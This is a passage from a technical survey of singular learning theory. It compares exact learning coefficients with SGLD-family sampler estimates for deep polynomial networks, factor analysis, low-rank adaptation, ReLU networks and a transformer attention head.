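(θ_1 + θ_2)² + 2θ_1⁴ + θ_2⁴.

The paper's algorithm plots each monomial's exponents as a point in the plane and finds where the diagonal enters the region above and to the right of these points. If it enters at (δ, δ), the candidate for λ is 1/δ. Here δ = 1, but the resulting candidate, λ = 1, is too large because the quadratic part is a perfect square. The algorithm detects the repeated root and substitutes u = θ_1 + θ_2. The loss is then comparable to u² + θ_1⁴, which gives δ = 4/3 and λ = ¾. The paper proves that a bounded number of such substitutions is enough for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients.

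The origin is an isolated zero at every depth, so half the codimension is always 1. With squaring between layers, the exact values and the SGLD estimates are:

| Layers | Exact λ | Half the codimension | SGLD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 | 0.677 |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 1 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 1 | 0.006 |

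A scaling argument explains the exact values. With L layers, multiplying W by t multiplies the output by t^q, where q = 1 + 2 + … + 2^(L−1) = 2^L − 1. Near the origin, the size of the output is comparable to ‖W‖^q, so the loss is comparable to the one-layer loss raised to the power q, which divides λ by q.

SGLD's estimates are too low at every depth, and the relative error grows from 10% to 75%. All runs used the same setting, 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵, so better tuning might reduce the error. The slow growth of the loss is again a likely cause. With five layers, the loss grows like the 124th power of distance along the line θ_1 = −θ_2, so it has little effect on a parameter until that parameter is of order 1. The noise in such a run typically moves a free parameter by only about 0.3.

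The paper also gives estimates for networks with third and fourth powers, bringing the total to ten models. SGLD ranks 42 of the 45 pairs correctly. In the three pairs it reverses, the true values differ by a factor of less than 1.5. SGLD can therefore rank models with very different λ correctly despite large errors in its estimates, but those errors can reverse the order of models with similar λ.

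### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations between p observed variables by k hidden factors. The model's covariance matrix is a diagonal matrix of noise variances plus ΛΛᵀ, where the p × k matrix Λ contains the loadings, the weights that connect factors to variables. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* proves that

λ = ¼ [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)], with m = 1,

for a typical covariance matrix that needs only r ≤ k factors. With one factor, there are special covariance matrices where λ is smaller still.

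If k = 1 but the variables are independent, then r = 0 and the formula gives λ = 3p/4. A model with one factor can reproduce a diagonal covariance matrix only if at most one loading is nonzero, so the solutions form p curves that meet where all loadings are zero. The model has 2p parameters, so half the codimension of these curves is p − ½, which is larger than 3p/4 when p is at least 3. With ten variables, λ is 7.5 and half the codimension is 9.5.

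The rule for monomials that gave λ(Q) explains the difference. Near zero loadings, the loss is comparable to p squares plus the sum of (ℓ_iℓ_j)² over all pairs of loadings. If each loading is assigned ½, every pair adds up to 1 and the total is p/2, so these terms contribute p/4 to λ. Half the codimension corresponds to using only the numbers 0 and 1, which requires a total of p − 1. Fractions offer no advantage in a two-layer linear network, where each product x_iy_j pairs a weight from one layer with a weight from the other. They can help in factor analysis because Λ multiplies its own transpose, so any two loadings can form a pair.

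Factor analysis could also serve as a large-scale test. With 100 independent variables and ten factors, the model has 1,100 parameters. The rows of Λ must be mutually orthogonal at a solution, which makes half the codimension 522.5, but λ is 300. An estimator that only counted dimensions would give a value 74% too high.

### Singular functions and singular weights

Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, studies a different kind of singularity, in the set of functions a network can compute. Many of these singular points are functions that a smaller network could also compute. Graziani calls a singular point exceptional if the function requires the whole network, with no idle or redundant neurons.

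A small example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of width two, two outputs and squaring as its activation. It computes the pair (u², v²), where u = x² + y² and v = x² − y². Since u² − v² = (2xy)², the network can obtain both outputs from the squares of u and v, or from the squares of u and 2xy. No symmetry of the network relates these two solutions. If the weights can be complex, a third solution uses the squares of v and 2xy.

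In the later note on learning coefficients, Graziani shows that such a function has λ = 4 and m = 1, the same as a typical function of this network. The network has 12 weights, and rescaling its four hidden neurons accounts for four dimensions of solutions, so λ is half the codimension. The different solutions lie far apart in weight space, and the loss near each one is quadratic in the remaining eight directions.

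λ does drop at solutions where the derivative of the map from weights to functions loses rank. Let D′ be the number of weights minus the dimension of the symmetries, and let s < D′ be the rank of the derivative. If no neuron is idle or redundant, Graziani proves that

λ ≤ (D′ + s)/4 < D′/2.

Each of the s quadratic directions adds ½ to λ, and each remaining direction adds at most ¼. If the symmetries account for all nearby solutions, D′/2 is half the codimension, so λ is less than half the codimension. None of the exceptional examples in Graziani's first paper is known to have this kind of degeneracy.

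In very small networks, λ can also fall below half the codimension at ordinary singularities. A network with one hidden neuron, a squaring activation, input weight a and output weight b has output ba²x², and its loss for a zero target is comparable to b²a⁴. At every solution with a = 0, λ is ¼, although half the codimension is ½.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a large network by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix. This product is a two-layer linear network, but changes in BA affect the loss only through their effect on the rest of the network. Ferry and colleagues approximate that effect as linear. They recover the two-layer value of λ if every relevant low-rank change affects the loss, but λ can be smaller if some changes don't.

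In their worked examples, λ still equals half the codimension, but one of their general results covers a case where it does not. Let B and A have rank one, and let the true update be a 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the data determine both diagonal entries of BA but only the difference between the off-diagonal entries. Adding z to both off-diagonal entries does not itself change the loss, but keeping the matrix at rank one requires changing the bottom-right entry by about z², which adds about z⁴ to the loss. The solutions form a curve in a four-dimensional space, so half the codimension is 3/2, but λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4.

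Ferry and colleagues also tested the two-layer case numerically, using features from a fixed ReLU network. When the true update had the maximum rank the model allowed, the estimates matched a prediction based only on the quadratic directions. When the true rank was 1 and the model allowed up to 8, the estimates were far above it. Estimators based on the Hessian would fail here for the same reason they fail at special points.

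### ReLU networks

Aoyagi extends the exact theory from linear networks to three-layer networks with ReLU activations, and then to softmax. Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions by which neurons are active, because the network is linear on each region. The analysis also removes neurons that are inactive on every input.

If a neuron stays inactive under small changes to the weights, its own weights do not affect the loss and contribute nothing to λ or the codimension. At the edge of this inactive region, the loss can be flat on one side and grow on the other. For example, if the input x is uniform on [0, 1] and the neuron computes max(0, x − 1 + t), its mean squared output is zero for t ≤ 0 and t³/3 for small positive t. Linear networks have polynomial losses, so they cannot test how a sampler handles this one-sided growth.

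### A check on a language model

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared two of their samplers, SGLD and RMSPropSGLD, on a transformer language model with four attention layers of eight heads each. They estimated the coefficient for a single attention head by varying its weights and holding all others fixed. They ran both samplers with four step sizes on checkpoints from throughout training, and they show the results for one head.

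RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes, and its loss had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, it failed visibly instead of returning a number. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate values with no sign of failure.

Nobody knows the true coefficient of this head, so the experiment measures the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy. RMSPropSGLD systematically overestimates the coefficient at generic points of small linear networks, and a similar bias at every step size would look like stability here. The experiment also left out SGHMC and SGNHT, which did best across both kinds of points in those networks.

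Success on linear networks is still relevant to transformers, because an attention head contains two linear products. A sampler that cannot handle such products in a linear network is unlikely to handle them in a transformer. The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. In this model, both products have widths 256, 32 and 256. Leaving biases aside, the head has 32,768 weights. If the matrices have full rank, changes of basis can move these weights along 2·32² = 2,048 dimensions without changing either product. At a minimum of the loss, λ is therefore at most half of the remaining 30,720 dimensions, or 15,360.

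The data can create much more degeneracy than these products do. Ferry and colleagues estimated λ for rank-8 updates to single attention matrices in RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, again using a linear approximation. The two-layer formula would give 6,112 if the data were enough to detect every relevant change, but with only 512 training examples, all their estimates were below 256.

Accuracy on linear networks therefore does not establish that the absolute estimates for a language model are accurate. It also does not show that a rise in the estimate during training reflects a rise in λ, because the kind of degeneracy may change during training, and the sampler's error may change with it. Most checkpoints are also not minima, and the exact local coefficient is defined only at a minimum.

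The algorithm for two-variable polynomials could make a small test of a sampler's accuracy possible. One might be able to fix all but two of a transformer's weights at their values at a minimum of the loss, compute λ exactly for the remaining two, and compare it with the sampler's estimate. This requires a polynomial with the same λ as the loss, and there is no general method yet for finding one.
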